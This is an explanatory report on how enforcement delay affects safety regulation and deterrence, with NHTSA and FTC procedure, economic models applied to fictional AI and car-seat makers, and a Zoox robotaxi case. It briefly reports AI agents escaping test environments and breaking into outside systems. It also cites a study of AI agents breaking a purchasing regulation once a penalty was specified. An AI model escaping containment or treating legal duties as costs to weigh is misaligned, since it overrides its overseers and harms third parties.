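# Enforcement delay in safety regulation, and what AI developers can do while an investigation is pending

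## From deployment to penalty: the terms and the stages

Enforcement delay is the time between a company putting a product on the market in breach of a safety rule and a regulator or court making the company address the breach. Every system that checks products after they go on sale has this delay, which can last years. It matters more for an artificial intelligence (AI) model than for a car model that stays in production for most of a decade, because the AI model's maker may replace it within months, before any case about it ends. Delay also changes how much a company gains by complying.

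*Enforcement latency* is the time from a noncompliant deployment to an outcome that binds the developer, such as a recall, an order, a fine or a settlement. Deployment means the first sale or release to users, and the developer is whoever made the product, whether a car seat or a chatbot. The latency depends partly on who has to check the product, and when.

### Who checks the product, and when

Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and may sell it at once; the regulator checks afterwards, if at all. Cars are sold this way in the United States, where the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issues no approvals or certificates. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of its compliance office, the agency has run a testing programme since 1968. It buys new vehicles from dealers, picks equipment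 at random from factories, distribution centres and shops, and pays independent laboratories to test them all.

Under *pre-market approval*, nobody may sell a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence and approved it. New drugs and new aircraft in the US need this approval, and one product can need more than one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on licensing AI models, uses aircraft as one template, in which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design and then separately certifies the maker to produce copies of it.

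The European Union's term is *conformity assessment*, which the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) defines as the process of demonstrating whether a product meets specified requirements. For some products the maker does the assessment itself, which is self-certification. For others, according to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance, the maker has to involve a *notified body*, a private or public organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out outside assessments. These products have to wait for an outside verdict, as they would under approval, but the assessor need not be a government agency.

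In a middle form, which one could call notify-and-wait, the maker tells the regulator what it plans to do, waits a fixed period, and may go ahead if the regulator has not acted by then. Large US mergers are the standard example. The companies file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, and with the Department of Justice, and one of the two reviews the deal. The FTC's guide to the process gives the first wait as 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy. If the reviewing agency wants more information, it sends a "second request" for documents. The companies then cannot close until they have substantially complied and, in most cases, waited another 30 days, after which they may close unless the agency has obtained a court order. If the regulator does nothing, the deal can therefore go ahead, whereas under an approval system the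 product would stay off the market.

### One product, from the shop to the court

Corrie, a fictional firm, makes a child car seat. Child seats fall under a federal vehicle safety standard, so Corrie certifies its own seat and starts selling it in month 0. The harness would fail the standard's test, but nobody at NHTSA knows that. The months below are made up, but the steps are the ones NHTSA follows.

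First, the failure has to be discovered. In month 9, an NHTSA contractor tests a seat from a shop and the harness gives way. Nine months is fairly lucky, since the agency tests only a selection of products each year and a bad seat could go untested for a long time. The other main route is complaints, which requires something to go wrong in use, people to report it, and somebody at the agency to notice the pattern. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General (2023), in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, counted 75,267 consumer complaints to NHTSA in 2019, of which 32,482 needed a closer look.

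A failed test does not automatically open an investigation. NHTSA first lets the manufacturer review the test procedure, the instrument calibration and the results, examine the failed item, and question the laboratory staff. A manufacturer with a plausible complaint about the test can prolong this review. In Corrie's case, the agency opens an investigation in month 11.

The agency next sends information requests, which are letters asking the maker for its own test data, customer complaints, injury claims and similar records. According to an older NHTSA presentation, makers had about six weeks to reply to the first letter. Makers often ask for longer, and the agency can add delay of its own. In one case described by the Inspector General, a manufacturer asked in April 2021 for an extension on documents due that June. NHTSA's managers agreed in April, but nobody told the investigator, and the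 memorandum recording the extension wasn't ready until four months after the original due date. Other agencies face more formal resistance. A company that receives a subpoena or a civil investigative demand from the FTC (both compel documents or testimony) can petition to limit or quash it. The full Commission rules on the petition, and if the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Corrie cooperates and answers by month 14.

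The agency then has to reach a decision, and this stage takes most of the measured time. NHTSA may first write to the maker to say that a recall is warranted. If the maker declines, the agency makes an initial decision of noncompliance, holds a public hearing, and then makes a final decision. Corrie's initial decision comes in month 24 and the final one in month 28.

Real cases can be much slower. The Inspector General's audit covered NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, which handles suspected safety defects in general rather than failures to meet a specific standard, so its figures are only a guide to a case like Corrie's. The office begins with a preliminary evaluation and upgrades the cases that merit it to an engineering analysis, which involves more testing. In a sample of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days, against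 a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days, against a target of 365. Eleven of the 27 were still open when the auditors counted, so the true durations are longer. In a smaller sample of eight from 2021, preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 296 days and the one engineering analysis for 307, though half of the eight cases were also still open.

Staff gave the auditors several reasons for the delays: a surge in correspondence, layers of management approval, extensions for manufacturers, and long discussions with manufacturers about how to fix the defect. Hiring did not obviously help, since the relevant divisions grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021 but opened about the same number of investigations each year. NHTSA has since lengthened its targets. *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* sets them at eight months for a preliminary evaluation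 and 18 months for an engineering analysis, so a case that goes through both can take more than two years and still be on schedule.

Some regimes, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, set no deadline. In *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission named three factors that decide how long an investigation lasts. One is the complexity of the case. The company controls the other two, which are how far it cooperates and how it uses its rights of defence. The Commission opened an investigation of the social network X in December 2023 and extended the part on recommender systems in January 2026.

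The remedy can follow quickly after a final decision. Under the U.S. Code, when the Secretary of Transportation (in practice NHTSA) makes a final decision that equipment does not comply, the Secretary must order the maker to notify owners and dealers and fix the problem. Corrie gets its order in month 29. Penalties and compensation can take longer. In the FTC's administrative process, the first order typically only requires a company to stop, and the company faces civil penalties if it then violates that order (FTC, 2025). Compensation for consumers must wait until the courts finish reviewing the order.

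Few cases go this far, and the long timeline applies to those that are disputed. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and opened 88 investigations, because manufacturers often agreed to a recall before the agency opened a formal case.

The last stage is appeal, which lengthens the latency only if the order does not take effect in the meantime. An FTC order generally binds the company 60 days after service, even if the company goes to court, unless the Commission or the court grants a *stay*, which suspends the order during the challenge. Orders to sell off assets are an exception and take effect only after all judicial review ends. This can take a long time because a contested FTC case may pass from an administrative law judge to the full Commission, then to a federal court of appeals, and possibly to the Supreme Court.

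Enforcement latency is the sum of these stages:

latency = detection + opening + information requests + finding + remedy + any time under a stay

For Corrie that is 9 + 2 + 3 + 14 + 1 = 29 months. If a court stays the order for a year, the total is 41 months. The *product life* of the seat, meaning how long it earns money before its successor replaces it, might well be shorter than either. Agencies' statistics usually count from when an investigation opens, so they leave out the time before detection, which would be 11 of Corrie's 29 months.

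The stages do not always come in this order. In the EU, the Commission can request information before it opens a case. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission sent both companies information requests in October, was still assessing their replies in early December, and might open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had therefore not opened an investigation nearly five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident. It is also unsettled whether the incidents breached the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts research and both happened during testing.

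### Investigation, allegation, finding, order

News reports often run these four words together, and the legal differences between them are large.

An investigation means only that a regulator is asking questions. In January 2026, the European Commission opened a case over the use of the chatbot Grok on X. It announced that it would assess whether the company had properly handled the risks (press release, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had not concluded that X broke the law. Many investigations are not public. The FTC, for example, normally keeps its own confidential until it files a complaint.

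An allegation is a regulator's stated view that a company broke a rule, before the company has had its full say. An FTC complaint is an allegation, and the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred to issue one. The European Commission's equivalent is a preliminary finding, which sounds more final than it is. In July 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) set out the Commission's provisional view of Meta, which owns both platforms, but Meta was not yet under any binding decision.

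A finding is a decision that the breach happened, made after the company has had a chance to respond. An order is a legally binding instruction, such as to recall the seats, stop the practice or pay money. Orders usually rest on findings, but a company that settles with the FTC can accept a binding order without admitting liability, and the FTC then never proves its case.

NHTSA and the FTC use the term "initial decision" for different stages. NHTSA issues one before the public hearing, and it is close to an allegation. At the FTC, it is an administrative law judge's ruling after a proceeding much like a trial, which makes it close to a finding.

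For the developer, the practical difference is in what it may go on selling. The usual default is that opening an investigation does not by itself take away the right to sell. Neither, in Corrie's case, does an allegation:

| Month | Event | Status of the case | Does anything stop sales? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Corrie certifies the seat and starts selling | None | No |
| 9 | The seat fails a laboratory test | Evidence, no case | No |
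| 11 | NHTSA opens an investigation | Investigation | No |
| 24 | NHTSA makes its initial decision | Allegation | No |
| 28 | NHTSA makes its final decision | Finding | No |
| 29 | NHTSA orders a recall and Corrie notifies dealers | Order | Yes, until Corrie fixes the seats |
| Later | A court restrains enforcement of the order | Order without force | No, while the restraint lasts |

The last two rows follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on sale or lease*, under which the ban on sales begins when the maker notifies the dealer of the defect or noncompliance. A maker that concludes its product does not comply must send that notice without waiting for an order, so Corrie could have made the ban start many months earlier.

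By default, nothing compels a maker to stop selling while a case is pending, but that does not make the sales lawful. US law forbids selling equipment that fails a safety standard, and a maker can face penalties later for what it sold during the case. Regulators and courts can sometimes intervene earlier with an *interim order*, which restricts conduct before the final decision.

### Approval time is a different delay

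People who complain about slow regulators often mean approval time, the wait between a maker's application and the regulator's approval. The maker bears this delay, because the product earns nothing until it can be sold. During enforcement latency, the product is already on sale and earning money, and its users bear the risk. If agencies lost half their staff, good drugs would reach patients later and bad car seats would stay on sale longer.

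The two delays also give companies different reasons to answer letters. Companies in a merger review do not have to comply with a second request, but they cannot legally close the deal until they comply, which the FTC calls a powerful incentive to hand over the information. Corrie's seats are already in the shops, so it loses no sales by taking an extension.

Both delays can affect the same product. After an aircraft design has taken years to win approval, the manufacturer may still build aircraft that do not match it. Enforcement latency then starts on the day the first nonconforming aircraft enters service.

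## How delay changes the incentive to comply

A company thinking about breaking a safety rule can compare what it would gain with what it would expect to pay. Enforcement delay affects both, because it determines how long the company collects the extra profit and how far off the penalty is.

### Becker's model of an offence

The usual starting point is Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, assumed that offenders have much the same motives as everyone else and simply face different costs and benefits. A person commits an offence if its expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes to that person) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the chance of conviction and U the person's utility,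 then

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − p × f. If the alternative is to earn nothing, the offence pays whenever Y is greater than p × f. If an offence brings in $10 million and has a one-in-four chance of conviction, the fine must therefore exceed $40 million to deter it.

Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine makes no difference to a risk-neutral offender. Because catching people is expensive and a fine only transfers money, Becker concluded that the cheapest policy for such offenders would be to convict very few and fine them enormously. But he recognized that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. Regulators have a similar problem. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), governance can reduce risk but can't prevent every failure, which makes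 it hard for a regulator to justify a stringent penalty for an isolated failure.

Becker's formula has no term for time. The gain is a single sum, and it makes no difference when the punishment arrives.

### Adding time

Let g be the extra profit per month a company earns by deploying without complying rather than complying. Let T be the latency and L the product life. The extra profit stops when a binding outcome arrives or when the company replaces the product, whichever comes first, so the total gain is g × min(T, L).

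On the other side, let p be the chance that the case ends in a finding and F the fine. The company pays at time T, and it can invest the money until then. With a discount rate r, a fine due at T costs only F × exp(−rT) today. Noncompliance therefore pays when

g × min(T, L) > p × F × exp(−rT)

This assumes that the company is risk-neutral, that no interim order stops it earlier, and that it keeps the profit it made.

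Dunnock, a fictional AI developer, releases a model without the safety tests the law requires. The model brings in an extra $100 million a month for six months, and then Dunnock replaces it. The case takes 24 months and has an even chance of ending in a finding against Dunnock. The discount rate is 10% a year.

The gain is 6 × $100 million = $600 million. Each dollar of fine has an expected cost today of 0.5 × exp(−0.2), or about 41 cents. The fine must exceed $600 million ÷ 0.41, which is about $1.47 billion, before compliance becomes the better choice. Most of that comes from the even chance of escaping, which alone would require $1.2 billion, and discounting adds the rest. (The formula leaves the profits undiscounted. Discounting them too would lower the figure to about $1.43 billion.)

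If a court or regulator stops sales after one month while the case still takes 24, the gain falls to $100 million and the break-even fine to about $244 million. The chance of a finding, the date of the fine and the discount rate stay the same.

The value of g is the least certain number here. It includes the direct cost of complying and the sales a company would have lost by releasing later. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get round the EU's AI Act, gathers estimates of up to €400,000 to bring a system into line, or as much as 17% on top of development costs. The €400,000 is trivial for a large AI company, but the 17% would not be. The lost sales are probably the larger part for a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion,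 or roughly $5.4 billion a month. Dunnock's $100 million would be under 2% of that monthly figure. If a breach were worth 10% of such a company's revenue, the break-even fine would be about $7.9 billion.

### When the order arrives after the product has gone

Dunnock's case ends in month 24, when the regulator orders it to withdraw a model it retired in month 6. Dunnock loses nothing by complying, so any remaining deterrence has to come from the fine.

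This also means a moderately faster regulator achieves little. The table gives the break-even fine for Dunnock's model and for a product with the same monthly gain that stays on sale for five years.

| Latency | Break-even fine, product life 6 months | Break-even fine, product life 60 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | $1.47 billion | $5.86 billion |
| 12 months | $1.33 billion | $2.65 billion |
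| 6 months | $1.26 billion | $1.26 billion |
| 3 months | $0.62 billion | $0.62 billion |

Cutting the enforcement delay from 24 months to 12 reduces the fine needed for the long-lived product by more than half. It reduces the fine needed for Dunnock by only about a tenth, entirely because of discounting. A shorter delay makes much difference for Dunnock only when the case can finish within six months.

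One advantage of a short product life is that each breach earns less. At a latency of 24 months, the fine for the five-year product must be four times as large as Dunnock's.

The formula treats each model separately. If Dunnock also skips the tests for its later models, L should be the life of the practice rather than of one model. The gain then runs for the whole 24 months, and the break-even fine is again $5.86 billion. A final order could still stop the practice if it covers more than the model named in the case, but regulators may not issue so broad an order. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, their enforcement policies often state or imply that a company which followed official guidance need only remedy the failure for the future, which may mean doing nothing if the model has been retired.

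### How long an AI model earns money

A leading AI model probably keeps its lead for less than six months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a capability index and a dated list of model releases. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, but the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The intervals between successive models show a similar pattern. The dates below up to May 2026 come from Epoch AI's list, and the two later ones come from 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news article on the pace of releases.

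| Product line | Releases | Days between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus | 4.5 (24 Nov 2025), 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| OpenAI, main GPT-5 models | 5 (7 Aug 2025), 5.1 (13 Nov), 5.2 (11 Dec), 5.4 (5 Mar 2026), 5.5 (23 Apr) | 98, 28, 84, 49 |
| Google, Gemini Pro | 2.5 (17 Jun 2025), 3 (18 Nov), 3.1 (19 Feb 2026) | 154, 93 |

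新智元 counted eight releases from Anthropic and six from OpenAI across their flagship lines between the start of 2026 and 22 September, a combined rate of one every 19 days. Rivals' releases also shorten a model's life. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models in the first week of September, according to a CNBC report relayed in IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026).

A release interval is only a rough guide to product life, because companies often keep selling the old model after releasing a new one. Usage data are a better guide. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models had a half-life of six weeks at Vercel, a company whose customers build websites and apps, and that models less than two months old carried most of the traffic. If Dunnock's extra profit halved every six weeks, the lifetime total would equal about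 two months of extra profit at the starting rate, and the break-even fine would be about $490 million. Vercel's customers may well switch faster than a bank or a hospital would.

Each of these figures is far below the two years or more that NHTSA's targets allow for a full investigation. The Opus line had five new versions in the ten months to September 2026.

### Harm, and companies that cannot pay

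Dunnock's calculation so far leaves out the harm its model does to other people. Suppose they lose $150 million a month. Over six months, they lose $900 million while Dunnock gains $600 million, and the breach is still profitable for Dunnock at any fine below $1.47 billion. The fine would have to be about $2.2 billion to make Dunnock weigh the harm in full.

Some harm also outlasts the product. If somebody uses the model to steal medical records, Dunnock cannot undo the theft by retiring the model or paying a fine. A faster final order would limit this kind of harm only if it came before the theft.

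Size is a further limit, since a company cannot pay more than it has. The law and economics scholar Steven Shavell studied this problem for accidents. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

x + a(x) × q × min(H, y)

Here a(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises. H is the harm if one happens, q is the chance that the victims sue, and y is the company's assets. A company that could do $5 billion of harm, with $1 billion of assets and a 50% chance of being sued, takes as much care as if the harm were $500 million, and a start-up with almost no assets takes almost no care.

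Prior regulation, which requires a company to meet a standard before it may operate, avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on anyone suing or on the company's assets. But in Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all, based on the average risk. Safe companies then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Regulation works better than liability when suits are unlikely enough, companies' assets are small enough, or the companies are similar enough.

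Using both regulation and liability is often better than using either alone. Liability pushes the more dangerous companies beyond the regulatory minimum, so the regulator can set that minimum lower than it otherwise would. Liability adds nothing if suits are so rare, or companies' assets so small, that no company does more than the minimum.

A companion article, Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay in full, whether it might escape a suit, and administrative cost. Frontier AI developers know their models better than any regulator, which favours liability. But the worst harms could exceed what a developer owns, and victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular model, both of which favour regulation before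 harm occurs. On cost, Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, favoured the negligence rule, under which a careless party pays for the harm it causes, because courts look at a company's care only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator checks compliance whether or not there is any harm.

Delay weakens liability in the same way as a lower chance of being sued. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a judgment due in two years has about 82% of the deterrent effect of one due today. Liability has an advantage over an order to withdraw a product, because the company still owes compensation after the product is gone.

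### The same sum for approval

Under pre-market approval, a noncompliant model never launches if the reviewers catch it, so its maker gains nothing that a fine would need to cancel. But compliant makers also have to wait for approval.

Suppose a model can earn money for six months before rivals' releases make it obsolete. If a three-month review delays its launch but not its obsolescence, the model loses half its time on the market. A drug that sells for ten years would lose 2.5% to the same review. A model isn't worth submitting if review takes longer than its product life.

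As a rough comparison, suppose that one release in ten breaks the rules and does net harm of h a month, and that each of the other nine brings its maker and users $300 million a month in benefits. If noncompliant models stay on the market for six months under self-certification, the average release costs society 0.1 × h × 6 months. Requiring approval after a perfect three-month review costs 0.9 × $300 million × 3 months, or $810 million per release. The two costs are equal when h is $1.35 billion a month, so approval is better only if noncompliant models do more harm than that. This threshold falls if breaches are more common or the review is shorter. It is very sensitive to the share of releases that break the rules, which nobody knows for frontier models and which would depend on how well fines deter violations.

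*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) formally models a third possibility, in which the rules lead noncompliant developers to choose to stay out of the market. A developer pays a fee to enter and receives a licence whose value depends on outcomes. The regulator designs the licences so that a developer whose AI model fails the requirement expects to lose money by entering. Because the fee is due on entry, enforcement delay does not reduce it. The scheme relies on developers acting rationally, and it doesn't physically stop one that miscalculates from entering.

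### What the evidence shows about speed

Research on crime supports part of this picture. *Five Things About Deterrence*, from the US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice, concludes that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of work since the 1960s, reached the same view. The Death Penalty Information Center, a US non-profit, quotes Nagin as calling the evidence for certainty "far more convincing and consistent". But p and F count equally in the formula, and Becker explained the difference by saying that offenders, on balance, like taking risks. It is less clear whether companies do, and a cautious company would respond more to the size of the fine than to its likelihood.

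Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues note in *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, a study of police areas in England and Wales, that empirical work only occasionally includes how quickly punishment follows an offence. The cleanest test comes from speeding tickets near Prague. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, used a backlog that delayed some tickets by up to three months, and later randomised the order in which officials processed about 11,250 more. Drivers who got a ticket became 34 to 44% less likely to speed, and the effect lasted. Whether the ticket came within days or after three months made no detectable difference to their speeding, but tickets sent four or more weeks late were 7 to 9% less likely to be paid on time.

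This result surprised many experts. In a survey by the same researchers, 48% of crime scholars thought that speed plays a major role in deterrence, although 35% knew of no evidence on it and another 22% called the evidence scarce. Other studies conflict. Crime is higher in Italian regions with slower courts, but a Czech reform that shortened criminal cases had only weak effects. A laboratory experiment found immediate punishment and the most delayed punishment equally effective. HOPE, a Hawaiian probation programme, had encouraging results with swift and certain sanctions, but it changed the certainty and severity of sanctions as well as their speed, and later trials of similar programmes failed to replicate the results.

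The null result fits the formula fairly well, because delay itself enters only through discounting, and at 10% a year a three-month delay takes about 2.5% off a fine. Delay matters to Dunnock mainly because the company keeps selling in the meantime. Similarly, drivers in the speeding study slowed down only once the ticket arrived, so an earlier ticket meant fewer fast journeys. The study is still weak evidence about companies, because the standard fine was about $40 and the study measured how people behaved after their own punishment, whereas Dunnock is deciding whether to offend in the first place.

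The formula may also misdescribe how people decide. Many companies obey a law because it is the law, and announcing a penalty can weaken that motive. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found this effect in AI agents when they gave twelve models a purchasing task under an environmental regulation, with certified suppliers costing nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. Specifying a penalty could lead a model to treat the legal duty as a cost calculation, which favoured breaking the rule. Some models treated the rule as binding however the researchers worded it, and compliance under identical conditions differed by 46 percentage points between models. If company managers behave similarly, a small published fine could produce less compliance than an unstated one.

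### Other costs of a breach

The formula includes only the fine, but companies face other costs. Repayment of profits is the easiest to add. If a finding also forces Dunnock to repay its $600 million, the break-even fine drops from $1.47 billion to about $866 million. Repayment alone would not deter Dunnock, because there is a 50% chance of no finding, in which case it keeps everything.

Private lawsuits add a second set of people looking for breaches, and the damages grow with the harm. But a lawsuit usually requires an injured person who can show what caused the injury, so lawsuits do little about a skipped test that hurts nobody.

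Reputational damage can come much sooner than either. Customers may leave on the day an incident becomes public, long before any finding, and the loss can carry over to the company's later models. The fast switching in Vercel's data suggests that business users could move to a rival within weeks, and they could come back just as quickly when the company's next model is better. But reputation does little to deter breaches that customers never hear of or don't mind.

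Personal liability makes the people who take the decision bear some of the consequences. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can penalise senior managers in finance who break its conduct rules. A manager is likely to be more cautious about a personal penalty than a large company is about a corporate one, and in Becker's model cautious people respond strongly to the size of a punishment. The threat of a penalty remains after the product is withdrawn, but delay can still weaken it, because a manager who expects to leave within a year may give little thought to a case that will take two years.

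## US vehicle standards: the maker certifies, the regulator checks later

Corrie, the fictional car-seat maker, could certify its own seats and start selling them because US vehicle law has relied on self-certification since 1966, when Congress passed the safety act that is now chapter 301 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Under the act, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are numbered requirements for brakes, mirrors, lights, child seats and so on. Standard 135, for instance, covers car brakes and requires a foot control to work them.

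Section 30112 of the chapter bans anyone from making for sale, selling or importing a vehicle or piece of equipment that a standard covers unless it complies and the maker has certified it. On a car, the certificate is a permanent label, usually in the door frame. The maker does not have to send NHTSA any test results first, and it can rely on simulations or engineering judgement instead of running the official test.

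A seller has not broken the ban if it can show that, despite taking reasonable care, it had no reason to know of the noncompliance. The ban also stops applying once somebody buys the vehicle to use, so an owner can resell a used car that never met the standard. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a similar test for certificates, under which nobody may issue one if, "in exercising reasonable care", they have reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect. A maker that misread a standard after careful work might therefore escape a fine, but it would still have to recall the product because the recall duty does not depend on fault.

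### Spot tests and audit queries

NHTSA's spot tests, like the one Corrie's seat failed, work well for questions a laboratory can answer, such as whether a harness holds under a given load. They are less useful when the company and the agency disagree about what a standard requires or whether it applies to the product.

NHTSA can open an *audit query*, an investigation into whether a company has met its legal duties, for disputes of that sort. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, the Inspector General's 2023 audit, lists one about how Mercedes-Benz ran its recalls, which closed after a $20 million penalty, and another about the possible sale of a school bus in breach of the sales ban. NHTSA had opened only seven audit queries since 2018 and had no active standard procedure for running them.

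An audit query is only a request for information. Before or after sending one, NHTSA can issue a *special order*, which is a legal demand for answers. In the Cybercab case described below, the company had to answer under oath.

NHTSA investigates suspected defects through the preliminary evaluation and engineering analysis described earlier. A car can meet every standard and still have a defect. This matters for self-driving cars because the standards mostly cover equipment, not how well the car drives. For example, NHTSA could conclude that a robotaxi without a brake pedal violates a standard without learning whether it runs red lights.

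### When the maker refuses a recall

Most investigations that find a problem end with the maker agreeing to take some action, which may not be a recall. For example, NHTSA evaluated Isuzu trucks that could move when the driver was trying to stop, and it closed the evaluation after Isuzu issued a repair bulletin and notified owners.

If NHTSA's engineers think there is a defect and the maker refuses a recall, the agency may put the case to a panel of specialists. If the panel agrees, NHTSA requests a recall, and a maker that still refuses faces the formal steps that Corrie went through.

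A maker that accepts that its product fails a standard can also petition NHTSA to treat the failure as inconsequential to safety. These petitions typically concern things like a misprinted label. NHTSA must publish the petition and take comments before it decides. If it agrees, the maker does not have to notify owners or fix the product. But the exemption does not legalise further sales, and NHTSA's decisions routinely state that dealers still may not sell the noncompliant items they have in stock.

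A maker can also challenge a final recall order in federal district court. According to FindLaw's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*, the maker must file in the state where it is incorporated or in the District of Columbia, and one court then hears all the suits over the same order.

While the case is in court, NHTSA can order the maker to send owners a provisional notice. Under *49 USC 30121* (OpenJurist), the notice must state that NHTSA has decided there is a defect or noncompliance, that the maker is contesting this in court, and what the agency's reasons and view of the risk are. A parent with a Corrie seat could then stop using it a year or more before the judgment. The notice doesn't shorten enforcement latency, but it lets owners avoid some of the harm in the meantime.

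### Can NHTSA stop sales by itself?

NHTSA can take a car off the market on its own only at the end of the process, when its final order triggers the ban on dealers' sales. Before then, it has to go through the Justice Department. Section 30163 of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General ask a federal district court to prohibit a violation of the vehicle safety chapter, or the sale of vehicles already judged defective or noncompliant.

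Before going to court, NHTSA must, when practicable, warn the company and hear its side. It must also give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, unless the violation is knowing and wilful. A court can still act if the agency skips these steps, so the government could go straight to a judge in an emergency. The section also doesn't require the government to finish an investigation first, but the government would have to persuade the judge with the evidence it had. Early in an audit, that may be little more than the company's own certificate.

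Imports are a partial exception. Congress has allowed NHTSA to write rules that make a company's imports conditional on, for example, letting inspectors in or carrying out an agreed recall. The provision exempts manufacturers that were already importing certified vehicles before the law changed in July 2012, including the long-established foreign carmakers.

### How long investigations take

The averages given earlier for preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses come from 27 investigations that the auditors drew at random from the 69 opened in 2018 and 2019. All but one missed its target. Audit queries were the slowest type, averaging 1,053 days, or nearly three years, but that average is the least reliable because the auditors' case list contains only three. NHTSA had no target for audit queries, so the auditors measured them against the 120 days it allowed for a preliminary evaluation.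 For 2021, the auditors picked eight of 31 cases by judgement, favouring those opened early in the year, and seven missed their targets.

In its reply to the auditors, NHTSA objected that it does not wait for an investigation to close before making a manufacturer fix a defect. It said it also keeps some cases open after a recall, to check that the repair works or to oversee a legal order. If so, the time a case stays open is longer than the enforcement delay, which ends when the recall begins.

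The auditors' own case list partly supports NHTSA. Three of the six preliminary evaluations in the 2021 sample closed with a recall that year, judging by the recall numbers, which begin with the year. One of the three was about Mercedes-Benz roof panels that came off at highway speeds. But other cases were slow. One investigation had been open since April 2018, and more than three years later the agency was still discussing the remedy with the manufacturer.

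The figures also leave out the time before a case opens. The auditors looked at the two highest-priority issues in each of the five divisions that investigate defects. More than eight months later, five of the ten were still under review with no investigation open, and three of those five had the most serious risk rating. The issues were 771 days old on average. In another case, NHTSA decided not to investigate because it understood from a conversation that the manufacturer would act soon. Four months later the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember the conversation.

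So the audit is good evidence that NHTSA misses its deadlines, but weaker evidence of how long unsafe cars stay unrepaired. The auditors did not calculate the number of days from first sale to recall, which would be a better measure of that.

### Zoox: three years of argument, then an exemption

Two robotaxi companies have certified vehicles that the standards did not foresee. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a carriage-like vehicle that can drive in either direction and lacks the usual driving controls. In July 2022, it announced that it had certified that the vehicle met every applicable standard. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's summary closing the case, calls Zoox an outlier for certifying the vehicle when it could have sought an exemption, which is permission to use vehicles that do not meet a standard.

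After seeing published pictures and descriptions, NHTSA thought the vehicle might not comply. It sent Zoox a special order on 6 September 2022, received answers on 7 November and opened an audit query on 3 March 2023. Its staff inspected two of the vehicles. In December 2024, 29 months after Zoox's announcement, the agency sent the company a report listing several apparent noncompliances.

In its June 2025 letter, *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114*, Zoox maintained that it had certified its robotaxi in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards. It noted that NHTSA had already accepted that some vehicles need no driver's seat and can do without some manual controls, which could make the remaining requirements look ambiguous. Zoox thought the agency could resolve the ambiguity by issuing an interpretation, but NHTSA's position was that only an exemption would do. Zoox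 applied for one to settle the matter, on the understanding that its robotaxis could stay on the road in the meantime.

NHTSA granted the exemption on 4 August 2025, two months after the request, and closed its 885-day audit the same day. Zoox had only just become eligible for the exemption programme, which covered only foreign-built vehicles until April 2025, as NHTSA explained when it announced the decision.

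As a condition of the exemption, Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicle met the standards. The audit covered 64 vehicles, and the exemption included all of them except some 2023 models that Zoox had already taken off public roads. The closing summary doesn't mention a fine or a recall, and NHTSA never made a final decision on whether the original certification was false.

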